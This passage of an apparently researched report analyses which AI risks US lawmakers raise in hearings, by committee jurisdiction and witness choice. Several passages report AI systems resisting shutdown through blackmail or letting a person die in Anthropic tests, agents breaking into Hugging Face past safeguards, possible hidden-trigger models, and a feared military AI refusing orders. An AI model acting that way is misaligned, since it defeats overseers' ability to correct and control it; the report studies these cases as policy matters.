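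These labels describe attitudes, so they can't be used to identify which risks a member worried about. Two Democrats labeled critical might be worried about different things. Chellie Pingree of Maine talked to Mathur about job losses, and Greg Landsman of Ohio about the cost of data centers and what chatbots say to children. Several Republicans, however, named the same concern, competition with China. Andy Barr of Kentucky called AI an economic issue, a national security issue and "a China issue".

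Mathur's sources were also statements and bills, not hearing questions, and members can issue a statement whenever they choose.

### How many members talk about AGI

*What Washington Says About AGI*, posted on the discussion forum LessWrong in January 2026, comes closer to measuring concern about loss of control. The study used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to search the web for every member's public statements about AI. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member from 0 to 100 on how seriously they took AGI, how much they worried about a threat to humanity, and how much competition with China shaped their views. The project cost a few hundred dollars.

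Claude found no substantial quotations about AI from 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress. *What Washington Says About AGI* lists 21 members as taking AGI seriously: ten Republicans, ten Democrats and Bernie Sanders, an independent. Of the 13 senators who questioned Altman in May 2023, only Blumenthal and Hawley are on the list.

Some members take AGI seriously without fearing loss of control. The author describes five of the 21, all Republicans, as worried only about losing a race to China. Two others, the Republican Bruce Westerman and the Democrat Elissa Slotkin, are mostly worried about losing that race. Nancy Mace, a South Carolina Republican, said that if the United States fell behind China, "all other risks will seem tame by comparison." Most of the members with the highest scores for concern about humanity were Democrats, but the author thought the plot of those scores looked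 mostly like noise.

The China scores were clearer. Most members who talked about AI brought up China, and the most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to talk only about China. This agrees with what Chamber of Progress found in the 2023 hearings, though the two projects used different methods and material.

The author acknowledges that language models are unreliable at rating things on a scale. To make the scores more stable, the program averaged the ratings GPT-4o could have given, weighted by their probability, instead of using the single rating it gave. The author checked many of the quotations and found few errors, but nobody repeated the search to see whether Claude had missed statements. The 151 members may include some who had spoken about AI in a hearing whose transcript was hard to find online.

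One commenter, who had recently started working in policy, pointed out that a member can express concern about a risk and then vote against every bill that addresses it. A member who asks about a risk in a hearing could do the same. The LessWrong scores differ from a count of hearing questions mainly because they depend on what a member has ever said about AI, in a speech, an interview or a post. Someone who raised superintelligence once on television could score highly without ever asking a witness about it.

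### Hearings in 2025 and 2026

Accounts of individual hearings fill some of the gap after 2023. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, sent a witness to three House hearings between April and June 2025. The first was about DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had surprised American lawmakers in January. The second compared European and state regulation of AI, and the third was about the federal government's use of AI. According to R Street, the DeepSeek hearing showed that winning an "AI Cold War" had become a top concern in Congress.

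In R Street Institute's *AI Policy in Congress Mid-2025* (2025), the same witness considered the race with China the dominant concern about AI in Congress by the middle of the year. The witness was not a neutral observer, having told the DeepSeek hearing that America's technological lead could no longer be taken for granted and suggested eight ways to beat China. But Zvi Mowshowitz, who worried about very different things, had a similar impression of a Senate hearing with Altman in May 2025. In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, he complained that it contained almost no mention of catastrophic risk, while senators and witnesses kept returning to how America would win the race.

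Loss of control did come up on 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the House select committee on competition with China titled "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". The committee's senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, played a clip from *The Matrix* and said it showed "a rogue AI army that has broken loose from human control" (U.S. Congress (2025)). He also said he was working on a bill that would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that apply to people.

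Krishnamoorthi showed the film clip in his opening remarks, which a member tally leaves out, but other members raised the subject with witnesses. Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, told one witness his testimony made clear that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was among "the largest existential threats that we face right now". She then asked a question about authoritarian governments. Transformer, the AI newsletter that quoted her in *Washington is waking up to AGI*, wrote that lawmakers' grasp of the subject would have been unthinkable a few months earlier.

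Mowshowitz, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, was also impressed by some of the questions but noted that most of the talk was about winning. Both writers were looking for questions about AGI, so the ones they quote are little evidence of how the rest of the time was spent. The LessWrong list includes Tokuda on the basis of what its author calls very limited public statements.

Members still had widely differing concerns in April 2026, when a House Oversight subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, was alarmed that federal workers might be entering sensitive government data into chatbots. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, asked whether using AI to put someone's likeness into pornography should be illegal. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, feared that an AI system might stop American forces from taking lethal action because it had decided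 the action was immoral (Office of Rep. Min's *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026)).

McGuire's worry is related to loss of control, since the machine would be acting against its users' intentions. Unusually, he feared that it would refuse to fight. A count of hearings would leave out all three remarks because a roundtable is not a formal hearing.

### Elections, children and loss of control compared

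The evidence that members asked more about elections than about loss of control is stronger than the evidence that they asked more about children than about loss of control. In the May 2023 tally, five senators asked about elections and none asked about loss of control. Misinformation was also one of the Democrats' main subjects in the 28 hearings that Chamber of Progress analyzed. But both findings date from the year before a presidential election, and neither shows whether the interest lasted. China seems to have been the leading subject in 2025, judging by the hearings that R Street's witness and Mowshowitz described.

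At the May 2023 hearing, one more senator asked about children than about rogue AI, a lead that disappears if borderline questions are counted. Later hearings probably widened the lead. Akin counted four hearings in a single week of September 2025, and their subjects included chatbots' harm to children. Nearly everyone who attends a hearing about children will ask about children, so a few such hearings could easily outweigh scattered questions about rogue AI elsewhere. No published figures show how much the lead has changed.

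Counts from outside Congress also suggest that loss of control was rarely discussed. Migineishvili and colleagues found that none of the state committee reports they studied discussed AI that pursues its own goals or conflicts with human goals, while 48 percent of the research papers on people and computers that they used for comparison did. The committees may have left some of their members' questions out of the final reports. Larger studies of legislators' speeches exist, but *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), which covers 33 parliaments, deals only with AI and work.

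The available counts also miss the period when the ranking was most likely to change. The Chamber of Progress analysis ends in 2023, and the LessWrong scores are from six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. By September 2026, members of both parties were floating policy proposals about the danger of such attacks, as LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Loss of control could rank well ahead of elections in a tally of hearings held since July 2026, even in an election year.

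## Committee jurisdiction: who calls the hearing

Congress has no standing committee on artificial intelligence. Existing committees each took up the part of AI that touched their own subjects. The House committee for schools and workplaces held hearings on AI and jobs, and the foreign policy committees held hearings on AI and China. Members asked mostly about their own committee's part. If this explanation is right, the number of questions about a risk depends heavily on which committees hold hearings, and a risk that falls outside every committee's subjects seldom comes up, however serious it is.

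### How committees acquire a new subject

House Rule X lists the subjects each House committee handles. Most of the list comes from precedents that Congress wrote into the rules in 1946. The list omits some topics and gives others to more than one committee, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Jurisdiction and Referral*. Precedents and informal agreements fill the gaps.

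*The Nature of Congressional Committee Jurisdictions* (King, 1994) distinguishes "statutory" jurisdiction, the subjects written into the rules, from "common law" jurisdiction, the subjects a committee has won through earlier decisions about bills. When a member introduces a bill on a subject that no committee clearly has jurisdiction over, the chamber's parliamentarians, unelected officials who advise on procedure, must send it to a committee within 24 hours. They look for the committee whose existing subjects are closest to the bulk of the bill, and their choice determines where later bills on that subject go.

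The House Commerce Committee's jurisdiction over health policy grew out of its work on shipping in the 1790s, which led to bills on safe navigation and then on quarantine at seaports. In 1798 Congress created the Marine Hospital Service to oversee quarantine, and the service later put hospitals along rivers where steamboat boilers often exploded. When yellow fever and cholera spread later in the century, the service was the only federal health organization that could help. By 1900 the committee had a claim to health bills in general, though Congress did not write this into the rules until 1946.

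To see how typical this was, King sorted the subjects of 2,534 hearings that the committee held between 1947 and 1990. The committee gained bills on 133 new issues in that period, and 110 of them (83 percent) arrived with a bill on a subject it already handled. A new issue therefore usually reaches a committee attached to an old one. A committee that handles labor law can easily claim AI and employment, but it is harder to say which existing subject would let a committee claim AI systems that escape human control.

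Jurisdiction limits hearings less than it limits bills, however. King's count of new issues relies on hearings about bills, roughly half of the total, because a hearing without a bill sets no binding precedent. A chair who holds a hearing just to learn about AI or to question a company doesn't need the parliamentarians' approval. James Florio, a New Jersey Democrat who led a Commerce subcommittee in the 1980s, used its authority over the Federal Trade Commission to get into antitrust and trade. "The legislative credentials and the jurisdiction give you a forum on almost everything," Florio said. King's *Turf Wars*, a book on the same subject, also attributes changes in jurisdiction partly to legislators seeking an electoral advantage, so the jurisdictional and electoral explanations overlap.

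*Structure and Opportunity* (Sheingate, 2006) examined 30 years of congressional attention to biotechnology and found that committees with broad jurisdictions were more active than committees with narrow ones. But the effect varied widely, even within a single policy area. Sheingate concluded that attention depends on how well an issue's characteristics fit the existing committees.

### What the explanation predicts

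If jurisdiction matters, questions should fall into different risk categories in different committees. Such a difference would be weak evidence on its own, because members try to get seats on committees whose subjects interest them. A member who worries about factory closures may join Education and Workforce, but would have asked about jobs on any committee.

A better test is to compare the questions one member asks in two committees. If jurisdiction shapes the questions, that member should ask about different risks in each, even though their voters and opinions are the same. A member who asks about the same risk in both is probably responding to personal conviction, the news or voters.

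Jurisdiction should also explain less of how the questions changed over time, because it changes slowly. If a committee asked about jobs one year and rogue agents the next under the same rules, something other than jurisdiction must explain the change.

### Twenty-eight hearings by committee

The web page *Hearings* lists 40 sessions from 25 March 2025 to 21 May 2026. Twenty-eight remain after excluding the eight listed under bills, most of which have no evident link to AI, and the four that the House Judiciary subcommittee with AI in its name held on unrelated subjects.

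| Committee | Hearings | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| House Education and Workforce | 6 | Jobs, training, teaching, workplace safety |
| House Energy and Commerce | 5 | Power grid, biosecurity, chatbots, health care, communications |
| House Financial Services | 3 | Financial technology |
| House Science, Space, and Technology | 2 | Power for data centers; the president's AI Action Plan |
| House Foreign Affairs | 1 | AI arms race with China |
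| House Homeland Security | 1 | Chinese companies DeepSeek and Unitree Robotics |
| House Oversight and Government Reform | 1 | The future of AI |
| Senate Commerce, Science, and Transportation | 3 | Winning the AI race; the AI Action Plan; useful applications |
| Senate Judiciary | 2 | Copyright; chatbots |
| Senate Foreign Relations | 1 | China's challenge to American leadership in AI |
| Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions | 1 | Benefits for patients, workers and children |
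| Senate Banking | 1 | AI in capital markets |
| Committee not identified | 1 | Chinese theft of American AI |

Nearly every committee stayed close to its usual subjects. The only clear exception is the House Oversight subcommittee's session on the future of AI, and Oversight's job is to look into anything the government does.

Having AI in a subcommittee's name made little difference, and these panels still spent much of their time on their older subjects. The three Financial Services sessions on the list were in the subcommittee on digital assets, financial technology and artificial intelligence, and one had not yet taken place when the list was made. All three had titles about finance or technology in general. The list probably understates these panels' work on AI, since it misses at least one AI hearing in the Judiciary subcommittee.

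Energy and Commerce, which has broad jurisdiction, fits Sheingate's finding. Four of its subcommittees covered five different aspects of AI. But Education and Workforce, which has a narrower remit, held one more hearing. All six of its hearings were part of the series "Building an AI-Ready America", which ran from January to April 2026. One committee's decision to hold a series can therefore lead to many questions about jobs even if members' concern about jobs hasn't changed.

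China was the easiest risk for committees to claim jurisdiction over. At least three committees held the four hearings whose titles refer to China or Chinese companies, since foreign policy and homeland security panels both have an obvious interest. Senate Commerce also held a hearing on winning the AI race. This may help explain why China dominated the 2025 hearings that R Street's witness and Mowshowitz described.

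No hearing title concerns elections, although the House Administration and Senate Rules committees deal with them. Their jurisdiction did not shrink between 2023, when senators often asked about election deepfakes, and 2025, so it doesn't explain the absence. The most likely reason is that the presidential election was over.

The titles show what the chairs wanted to discuss, and some chairs also explained their priorities at length. When Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, opened a Senate Commerce subcommittee hearing in September 2025, he said the panel had "wide jurisdiction over issues central to creating good paying jobs". He then talked about jobs, economic growth and China. Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the full committee, called the race with China "existential to the future of the American economy" and presented a framework for AI laws. Its five aims included faster permits, free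 speech and protection from fraud. None dealt with AI systems that people cannot control, according to the printed record, *AI’ve Got a Plan* (Senate Commerce Committee, 2026).

Budd's next AI hearing, in March 2026, was titled "Less Hype, More Help". He asked all four witnesses whether better access to government data would help their AI projects, according to Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026). Both choices reflect the chair's favorable view of the technology. Commerce also handles consumer protection, so another chair could have held a hearing on unsafe AI products under the same jurisdiction.

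### No committee for loss of control

None of the 28 hearings had loss of control as its announced subject. Existing committees do cover parts of it. Homeland security panels are concerned with AI systems that break into computers, health panels with systems that help make a virus, and banking panels with systems that sell bad financial advice. But no committee is regularly responsible for asking whether people could still correct an AI system that had stopped obeying them.

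The Hugging Face incident shows how the subject can reach a committee anyway. In June 2026, a month before the incident, the House Homeland Security subcommittee on cybersecurity held a hearing on how the most advanced AI models and agents were changing cybersecurity and infrastructure protection (Hendrix, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*, 2026). In the break-in, OpenAI's agents used a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker. On 3 August the subcommittee's Republican chairman, Andy Ogles, and its senior Democrat, Delia Ramirez, announced that they had asked OpenAI for a briefing on how the models had got around the safeguards and why nobody noticed sooner (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident*, 2026).

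Those questions concern loss of control, but the subcommittee could claim jurisdiction over them because the agents had broken into somebody's computers. If an AI system had only deceived its developers or resisted shutdown inside a company's own laboratory, it would have been less clear which committee should ask about it.

King's account suggests that a bill could settle which committee has jurisdiction. Once a member introduces a bill like the AGI Safety Act that Krishnamoorthi was working on in June 2025, the parliamentarians have to refer it to a committee, which then gains a claim to similar bills. If the parliamentarians see it mainly as a commerce bill, the subject will probably go to committees that also want American companies to grow quickly.

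### The China committee, 25 June 2025

The House Select Committee on the Strategic Competition Between the United States and the Chinese Communist Party deals only with China, so its jurisdiction predicts questions about China. But Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, called its hearing of 25 June 2025 the most "AGI-serious" discussion Congress had ever had, which jurisdiction does not easily explain.

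Fourteen members asked questions. The tally below is based on the official transcript, the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025).

| Member | Risk categories | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| John Moolenaar (R-Michigan), chair | China | Immigration of skilled researchers |
| Raja Krishnamoorthi (D-Illinois), ranking member | Children; China; loss of control | What AI can infer from a diary |
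| André Carson (D-Indiana) | Elections and deepfakes | None |
| Darin LaHood (R-Illinois) | China | A ban on state AI laws |
| Neal Dunn (R-Florida) | Loss of control; China | None |
| Seth Moulton (D-Massachusetts) | Misuse | State AI laws |
| Dusty Johnson (R-South Dakota) | China | None |
| Ritchie Torres (D-New York) | China | Clean energy |
| Ashley Hinson (R-Iowa) | China | Conflicts of interest at Anthropic |
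| Shontel Brown (D-Ohio) | Jobs | None |
| Zach Nunn (R-Iowa) | Misuse; China | None |
| Jill Tokuda (D-Hawaii) | China; loss of control | Who should pay for infrastructure |
| Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) | China | Electricity supply |
| Ro Khanna (D-California) | Jobs | Compulsory outside checks on risky AI |

Ten members asked about competition with China, three about loss of control, two each about jobs and misuse, and one each about children and elections. Nobody asked about privacy, discrimination or copyright. In the Judiciary subcommittee's hearing of May 2023, none of the 13 senators asked about China in the sense used here. This large difference is to be expected given the committees' different jurisdictions.

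Several codes are debatable. Carson asked about information warfare "beyond" deepfakes, so "elections and deepfakes" is only the nearest category. Dunn asked what to watch for "in the Chinese AI world", which may refer more to dangerous behavior than to China getting ahead. Krishnamoorthi objected that DeepSeek stores its users' data in China, but his question was about the government's own data, so it does not count under privacy.

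Moran's case matters most. He said that AI would soon do its own research and solve problems "in ways sometimes that we can't control", and asked how the United States could make the most of this while keeping China from doing the same. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, replied that nobody would want an AI to design its own successor if it occasionally tries blackmail. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said the danger would start once a system could build its successors. Both answers were about loss of control, but Moran's question was about the race with China, so he counts only under China, just as Blumenthal counted only under jobs in May 2023. A looser rule would raise the total to four.

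### Whether the China frame helped

Krishnamoorthi's opening statement moved from China to loss of control and back. He showed news footage of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun and announced a bill to keep Chinese AI models out of the federal government. He then played a clip he introduced as part of *The Matrix*, with its rogue AI army. Moments later, he said that China was making "an all-out push to dominate AGI" to watch and suppress Americans, which is a different danger from AI acting outside human control. He then said that neither American nor Chinese AI should be released until people knew it was safe.

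Krishnamoorthi is counted under loss of control because of his last question. Anthropic had run an experiment with an AI it named Alex, which learned that a human named Kyle wanted to replace it. Krishnamoorthi asked Clark to confirm that Alex, when given the chance, had let Kyle die to save itself. Clark first explained that the company tests its models in extreme situations, then answered "Correct" when pressed.

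Dunn was the only member who began with loss of control. He described an Anthropic test in which its model Claude tried to blackmail an engineer to avoid being turned off. "Should I be worried, and if not, why not?" he asked. Clark said no, because American companies look for such behavior and publish what they find, but nobody would know if a Chinese model did the same. Dunn then asked whether Chinese AI could behave well for six months and then change. Clark said a hidden instruction of that kind was possible and very hard to detect. "I am not sure I feel a lot better," Dunn said, and moved on to the mistakes Congress might make.

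Tokuda reached the subject after asking about cuts to federal agencies and who should pay for new infrastructure. She asked whether authoritarian states might lose control of their own AI systems and whether the consequences would be global. She then asked whether loss of control "by any nation-state, including our own" could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. This was the hearing's most direct question about loss of control, and the only one that applied the risk to the United States as well as its rivals. Her time had run out, so she asked the witnesses to answer in writing.

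Johnson's reaction shows how fear of AI could turn into a reason to hurry. He told Beall that the day's testimony had probably "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Then he said, "We have got to win," and asked if it was risky to put data centers abroad. Beall had said during opening statements that the country might face a crisis if any nation developed superintelligence, particularly a hostile one. Johnson restated this as a crisis that would follow if America lost the race. He then asked Clark and Thomas Mahnken, the head of a defense research center, how much a focus on safety would slow the country down. Clark said there was no trade-off so far and compared AI safety to seat belts, which help sell cars. Mahnken said too much emphasis on safety would "absolutely" reduce speed.

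AGI and superintelligence were probably easier to raise in the China committee, because they were obvious topics for a panel on technological rivalry and fell within its jurisdiction. Torres, for example, predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would be the superpower of the century. A Republican could also express concern about a Chinese model without calling for rules on American companies.

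A committee with a single theme can draw attention to it even without power over legislation. Lewallen (2018), in *Congressional Attention and Opportunity Structures*, studied the House select committee on energy independence and global warming, which raised attention to those issues with its chairman, Ed Markey, between 2007 and 2011. The China committee also cannot write legislation, so members who want it must introduce bills that other committees will handle.

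But the same framing made the subject harder to pursue. None of the three members who asked about loss of control asked a witness how to prevent it. Clark answered Dunn by pointing to China, Tokuda got no spoken answer, and Johnson concluded that America should go faster. Transformer found a real focus on safety at the hearing, alongside the expected focus on beating China. The tally supports this, but the gap is wide, at ten members to three.

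Jurisdiction alone can't explain the questions about loss of control, because Clark and Beall had both raised the subject in their opening statements. AI had also advanced in the two years since Altman's first hearing. Legislators might not have asked such questions at a China hearing with different witnesses.

### Josh Hawley's two subcommittees

Hawley has chaired AI hearings in two committees. In September 2025, as chairman of the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on crime and counterterrorism, he held a hearing on the harm done by AI chatbots. A year later he chaired one on rogue AI agents in the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs subcommittee on disaster management, the District of Columbia and the census. This appears at first to confirm the prediction, since the same senator turned from harm to children in one committee to loss of control in the other.

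The fit is loose, however, since nothing in the second subcommittee's name suggests AI or even computer security. The hearing's title made the connection with the words "Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Homeland Security & Governmental Affairs Committee, *Rogue AI*, 2026). Hawley could probably have justified the same hearing in the crime subcommittee, because breaking into computers is a crime. Liu reports that an advocacy group sued OpenAI over the break-in under California's computer-access law the day before the hearing.

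The crime subcommittee did not limit Hawley to one risk either. In July 2025, two months before the chatbot hearing, it held one on AI companies' mass copying of copyrighted works. Harm to children and copyright are separate categories, but both hearings involved the accusation that companies had harmed people and should be held accountable.

Hawley brought that charge to the disaster subcommittee too. In May 2023 he had asked Altman and the other witnesses about giving people a right to sue AI companies. In September 2026 he told the "Rogue AI" hearing, "if you break it, you pay for it," and promoted a forthcoming bill to make companies liable for attacks by their agents. He raised the same remedy at both hearings for different risks, so jurisdiction may affect which harm a senator talks about more than what he wants done about it.

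It also gave Hawley somewhere to speak. His call for new AI regulation put him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The Commerce Committee, under Cruz, had devoted its AI hearings to competitiveness. Because subcommittee chairs can call their own hearings, a senator who disagreed with that emphasis could put the opposite one on the record. In this case, overlapping jurisdictions helped loss of control get a hearing, even though no committee was in charge of the subject.

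The comparison cannot separate the effect of the committee from that of the news, because both changed at once. Hawley opened his inquiry in response to OpenAI's own report on the Hugging Face break-in and called the company's conduct "reckless", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Without the break-in, he might not have held the hearing in any committee.

A fairer test would compare two hearings held close together. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, sit on both Judiciary and Commerce. Both spoke at the Commerce subcommittee's hearing on the AI Action Plan on 10 September 2025, six days before the Judiciary hearing on chatbots. Their voters and the news would have been nearly the same both times, so if they questioned witnesses at each hearing, any difference in the risks they raised would be better evidence that jurisdiction matters than Hawley's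 two hearings are.

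## Witness selection: how the panel shapes the questions

Members of the China committee may have asked about loss of control because two witnesses had just described it. If so, whoever selects the witnesses indirectly determines many of the questions.

Staff who draft members' questions can work from the witnesses' written statements, and may also talk to witnesses beforehand. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who testified in September 2024, mentioned meeting with staff. By the time members ask their questions, the witnesses have given them subjects, proposals and quotable sentences to use.

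If the choice of witnesses shapes the questions, the same members should ask about different risks when the panel changes. The Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law is a good test because its jurisdiction and leaders stayed the same while its witnesses changed. Its September 2024 hearing was its sixth on AI in that Congress, according to a press release distributed by Public (2024), and Blumenthal was the chair and Hawley the ranking member throughout.

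### The July 2023 panel

On 25 July 2023, ten weeks after hearing Altman, Montgomery and Marcus, the subcommittee heard Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley.

Amodei, Bengio and Russell all warned about loss of control. Amodei did so mainly in his written testimony and spent his spoken remarks on misuse, predicting that within two to three years AI might help many more people carry out large biological attacks. Bengio listed "loss of control of superhuman AIs" among the risks and asked for research on countermeasures against rogue systems. Russell, who had spent most of the previous decade studying how people could keep power over machines more capable than themselves, proposed a kill switch for any system that broke into other computers or copied itself.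 He made the proposal three years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Four senators asked questions, and all four had also asked questions in May. The table compares their member tallies, using the transcript Hendrix published for the July hearing.

| Senator | Risk categories, May 2023 | Risk categories, July 2023 | Other questions in July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Richard Blumenthal (D-Connecticut), chair | Jobs; privacy | Elections and deepfakes; misuse; China; loss of control | A right to sue; reports of AI failures |
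| Josh Hawley (R-Missouri), ranking member | Elections and deepfakes; privacy | China; privacy | Google's stake in Anthropic; the pay of Kenyan workers |
| Amy Klobuchar (D-Minnesota) | Elections and deepfakes; copyright | Elections and deepfakes; misuse | Researchers' access to platform data |
| Marsha Blackburn (R-Tennessee) | Copyright; privacy; elections and deepfakes | Copyright; privacy | Whether the industry can regulate itself |

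Only Blumenthal asked about loss of control. He described a superhuman AI that might develop a pandemic virus on its own, decide who should be president or poison Washington's water supply. He asked whether countermeasures were "within our reach as human beings". Amodei said the first need was to measure the danger, and worried there wasn't enough time. Bengio estimated that good regulation could make a rogue AI perhaps a hundred times less likely, but not impossible. Russell suggested redesigning computers so they run only code they can prove is safe.

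Later Blumenthal asked whether the law should require "safety brakes", a way to shut an AI system down, as a condition of testing and auditing. Amodei agreed, expecting that at least one system would pass its tests and then turn out to be dangerous. These questions were about prevention, unlike the China committee's two years later.

Blumenthal's questions drew on the written testimony. He repeated an anecdote about nuclear physics from Russell's testimony and named Russell as a source of the shutdown idea. He also used Bengio's word "countermeasures."

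The other three senators mostly kept to their earlier interests. Klobuchar said that elections were "not as much our focus today" but asked about them. She chaired the Senate Rules Committee, which was working on bills about AI in campaigns. Blackburn returned to privacy and musicians' earnings, and told a story about a country singer who had to refresh a Spotify playlist 13 times before it suggested a song by a woman.

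Hawley took a subject from the panel but changed its focus. He noted that the first recommendation in Amodei's written testimony was to secure the AI supply chain. Amodei mainly wanted to keep chips and AI models away from people who would misuse them. Hawley instead asked about banning Chinese components and what would happen to AI production if China invaded Taiwan. When Amodei suggested thinking "a little bit in the other direction", Hawley went back to Taiwan. His question about Kenyan workers, who had screened violent and sexual text for ChatGPT, came from a newspaper article published that day.

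Some of these codes are open to dispute. Blumenthal asked which countries were closest to the United States in AI, and whether China was one, partly to learn whom to bring into an international body. Hawley's question about Taiwan concerned a cutoff of chips more than a Chinese lead in AI. He also described how AI could aim false information at particular voters, but he asked Amodei whether Google would gain extraordinary power, so his question doesn't count under elections. None of these choices affects the result for loss of control.

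The share of questioners who asked about loss of control rose from none of 13 in May to one of four in July, but that comparison exaggerates the change. Nine of the May questioners did not ask questions in July, on a day when, as Blumenthal noted, many senators were flying back to Washington. Of the four who asked questions both times, one raised loss of control only in July.

Outside the hearing room, the senators' offices did not lead with loss of control either. Senator Blumenthal's office put election security first in *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*. Senator Hawley's office listed the role of large technology companies, supply chains and jobs sent overseas in *Hawley, Blumenthal Hold Hearing On Principles For Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023).

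### The insiders of September 2024

On 17 September 2024 the subcommittee heard from four people who had worked at AI companies or helped govern them. Helen Toner had served on OpenAI's board, and William Saunders had worked there on techniques for controlling AI. Mitchell had been a researcher at Google, and David Evan Harris had worked on elections and responsible AI at Facebook and its parent company, Meta.

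Toner told the senators that many people at the leading companies thought human-level AI could, in the worst case, cause human extinction. Saunders testified that nobody knew how to make such systems safe and controllable, and that the OpenAI team assigned to the problem no longer existed. The panel therefore gave senators as much reason to ask about loss of control as the July 2023 panel had.

Seven senators asked questions, according to the transcript Hendrix published, and two came close to asking about loss of control. Blackburn asked Toner how systems that think differ from systems that act without people, whether they carried different threats, and how they related to AGI. Toner replied that her research center was about to publish a paper on this. She said that such agents were still basic but that all the top companies she knew of were working on them. Blackburn did not ask what would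 happen if an agent acted against its user's wishes, so under a strict rule her question does not count as one about loss of control.

Blumenthal quoted Jan Leike, who had led Saunders's team before resigning, as saying that OpenAI was not on course to solve its safety problems, and asked whether the witnesses agreed. Saunders began with biological weapons, cyberattacks and the theft of models, then added that future models might be smarter than their supervisors and cause harm on their own. Blumenthal's question was about whether a company took safety seriously, not about a particular risk.

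Near the end, Blumenthal asked the witnesses to predict when AI would be as smart as people. Saunders said he had estimated at least a 10 percent chance of something "catastrophically dangerous" within about three years. Mitchell doubted that "human-level intelligence" had a clear meaning.

The panel had more influence on questions about companies' conduct. Hawley read out Altman's May 2023 assurances about safety and asked Toner whether they were accurate. She said the description was defensible, but the real issue was how much safety work was enough and who decided. Blumenthal asked about shrinking safety teams, whistleblower protection and whether companies rewarded safety work. These subjects suited former employees much better than they would have suited Altman.

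Other senators used the testimony to raise topics they already cared about. Klobuchar quoted Mitchell's advice that companies should study the foreseeable effects of a technology before releasing it. She then asked about payment for journalists, the subject of her bill with John Kennedy and of a letter she had sent the week before, and went on to election deepfakes.

Hawley and Blumenthal also asked about competition with China, but they took a different approach from the China committee. Toner had written that the race was real but no excuse for inaction, and Hawley invited her to explain. His question would go in the same category as one from a member who wanted to speed up AI development, because questions are categorized by subject, not by the questioner's view.

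Many other questions, such as Kennedy's on licensing and liability, were about remedies that would apply to several risks. These questions didn't mention loss of control, but Harris gave a reason not to conclude too much from that. He had met hundreds of researchers at conferences who were trying to stop AI from wiping out humanity, and he and they agreed almost entirely about policy. They wanted liability, licensing and registration, as he did for deepfakes and bias.

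### Industry claims that senators repeated

Witnesses can also influence how members talk about AI in general. Leach found three recurring claims in industry testimony across the subcommittee's six hearings: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies must lead because AI carries national values.

Leach argues that senators repeated these claims without the caveats. They did repeat the claims, but Leach's two examples are weak evidence that they dropped the caveats. Altman had said in May 2023 that AI might one day help to cure cancer and address climate change, but that current systems couldn't. In July, Blumenthal spoke of "enormously productive uses", including curing cancer and new technology to help stop climate change. But in his next sentence, which Leach does not quote, he called them "potentially productive uses". Leach's other example,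 a remark by Dick Durbin, also refers to AI's "positive potential".

The order of the quotations also matters. For the second claim, Leach pairs William Dally of the chip company NVIDIA, who said the AI genie was "already out of the bottle", with Cory Booker, who said nobody could put it back. Booker spoke at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have borrowed the image from Dally. Chris Coons also worried at the first hearing about Chinese AI that reinforces Communist Party values, before Dally testified about preserving the American lead. Senators and executives may both have picked up ideas already common in Washington.

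Leach also sees resignation in Blumenthal's prediction that a pause in AI development wouldn't happen. Blumenthal did liken the industry to a gold rush without law enforcement, but in the same hearing he called for a federal agency and asked about mandatory safety brakes, so he had not given up on regulating the technology.

The technology industry's share of these panels depends on who counts as industry. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of sixteen participants, but the study's own total is 21 witnesses. Its appendix labels eight of them as technology industry only, three as industry plus something else (Marcus, Bengio and Mitchell), and two as formerly industry (Toner and Saunders). The industry's share is therefore 38 percent on the narrowest count, 52 percent with the mixed cases and 62 percent with the former industry witnesses as well. It rises to two thirds with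 Harris, who worked at Facebook and Meta from 2018 to 2023 but is labeled an academic formerly in civil society. Leach describes the participants as "overwhelmingly" from the industry, which is too strong for the narrower counts, and the wider counts include some of the industry's sharpest critics.

One objection to Leach is that the panels also included scientists worried about extinction. Bengio and Russell had both signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause. In *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* (2023), the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended witnesses and members for a substantive discussion of existential risks. Warnings also came from within the industry, as Altman and Amodei both raised the possibility of AI systems that copy themselves.

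That reply shows that industry witnesses did not keep loss of control off the agenda, but it does not answer Leach's main complaint, which is that speculation about future AI distracts from present harms such as scams against older people and pollution in Black communities. Russell, who warned that machines might take control, also valued human-level AI at $14 quadrillion or more, and Leach cites that figure as an example of the first claim. On this view, a panel of worried scientists also takes the industry's forecasts for granted.

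### Whether testimony changes the law

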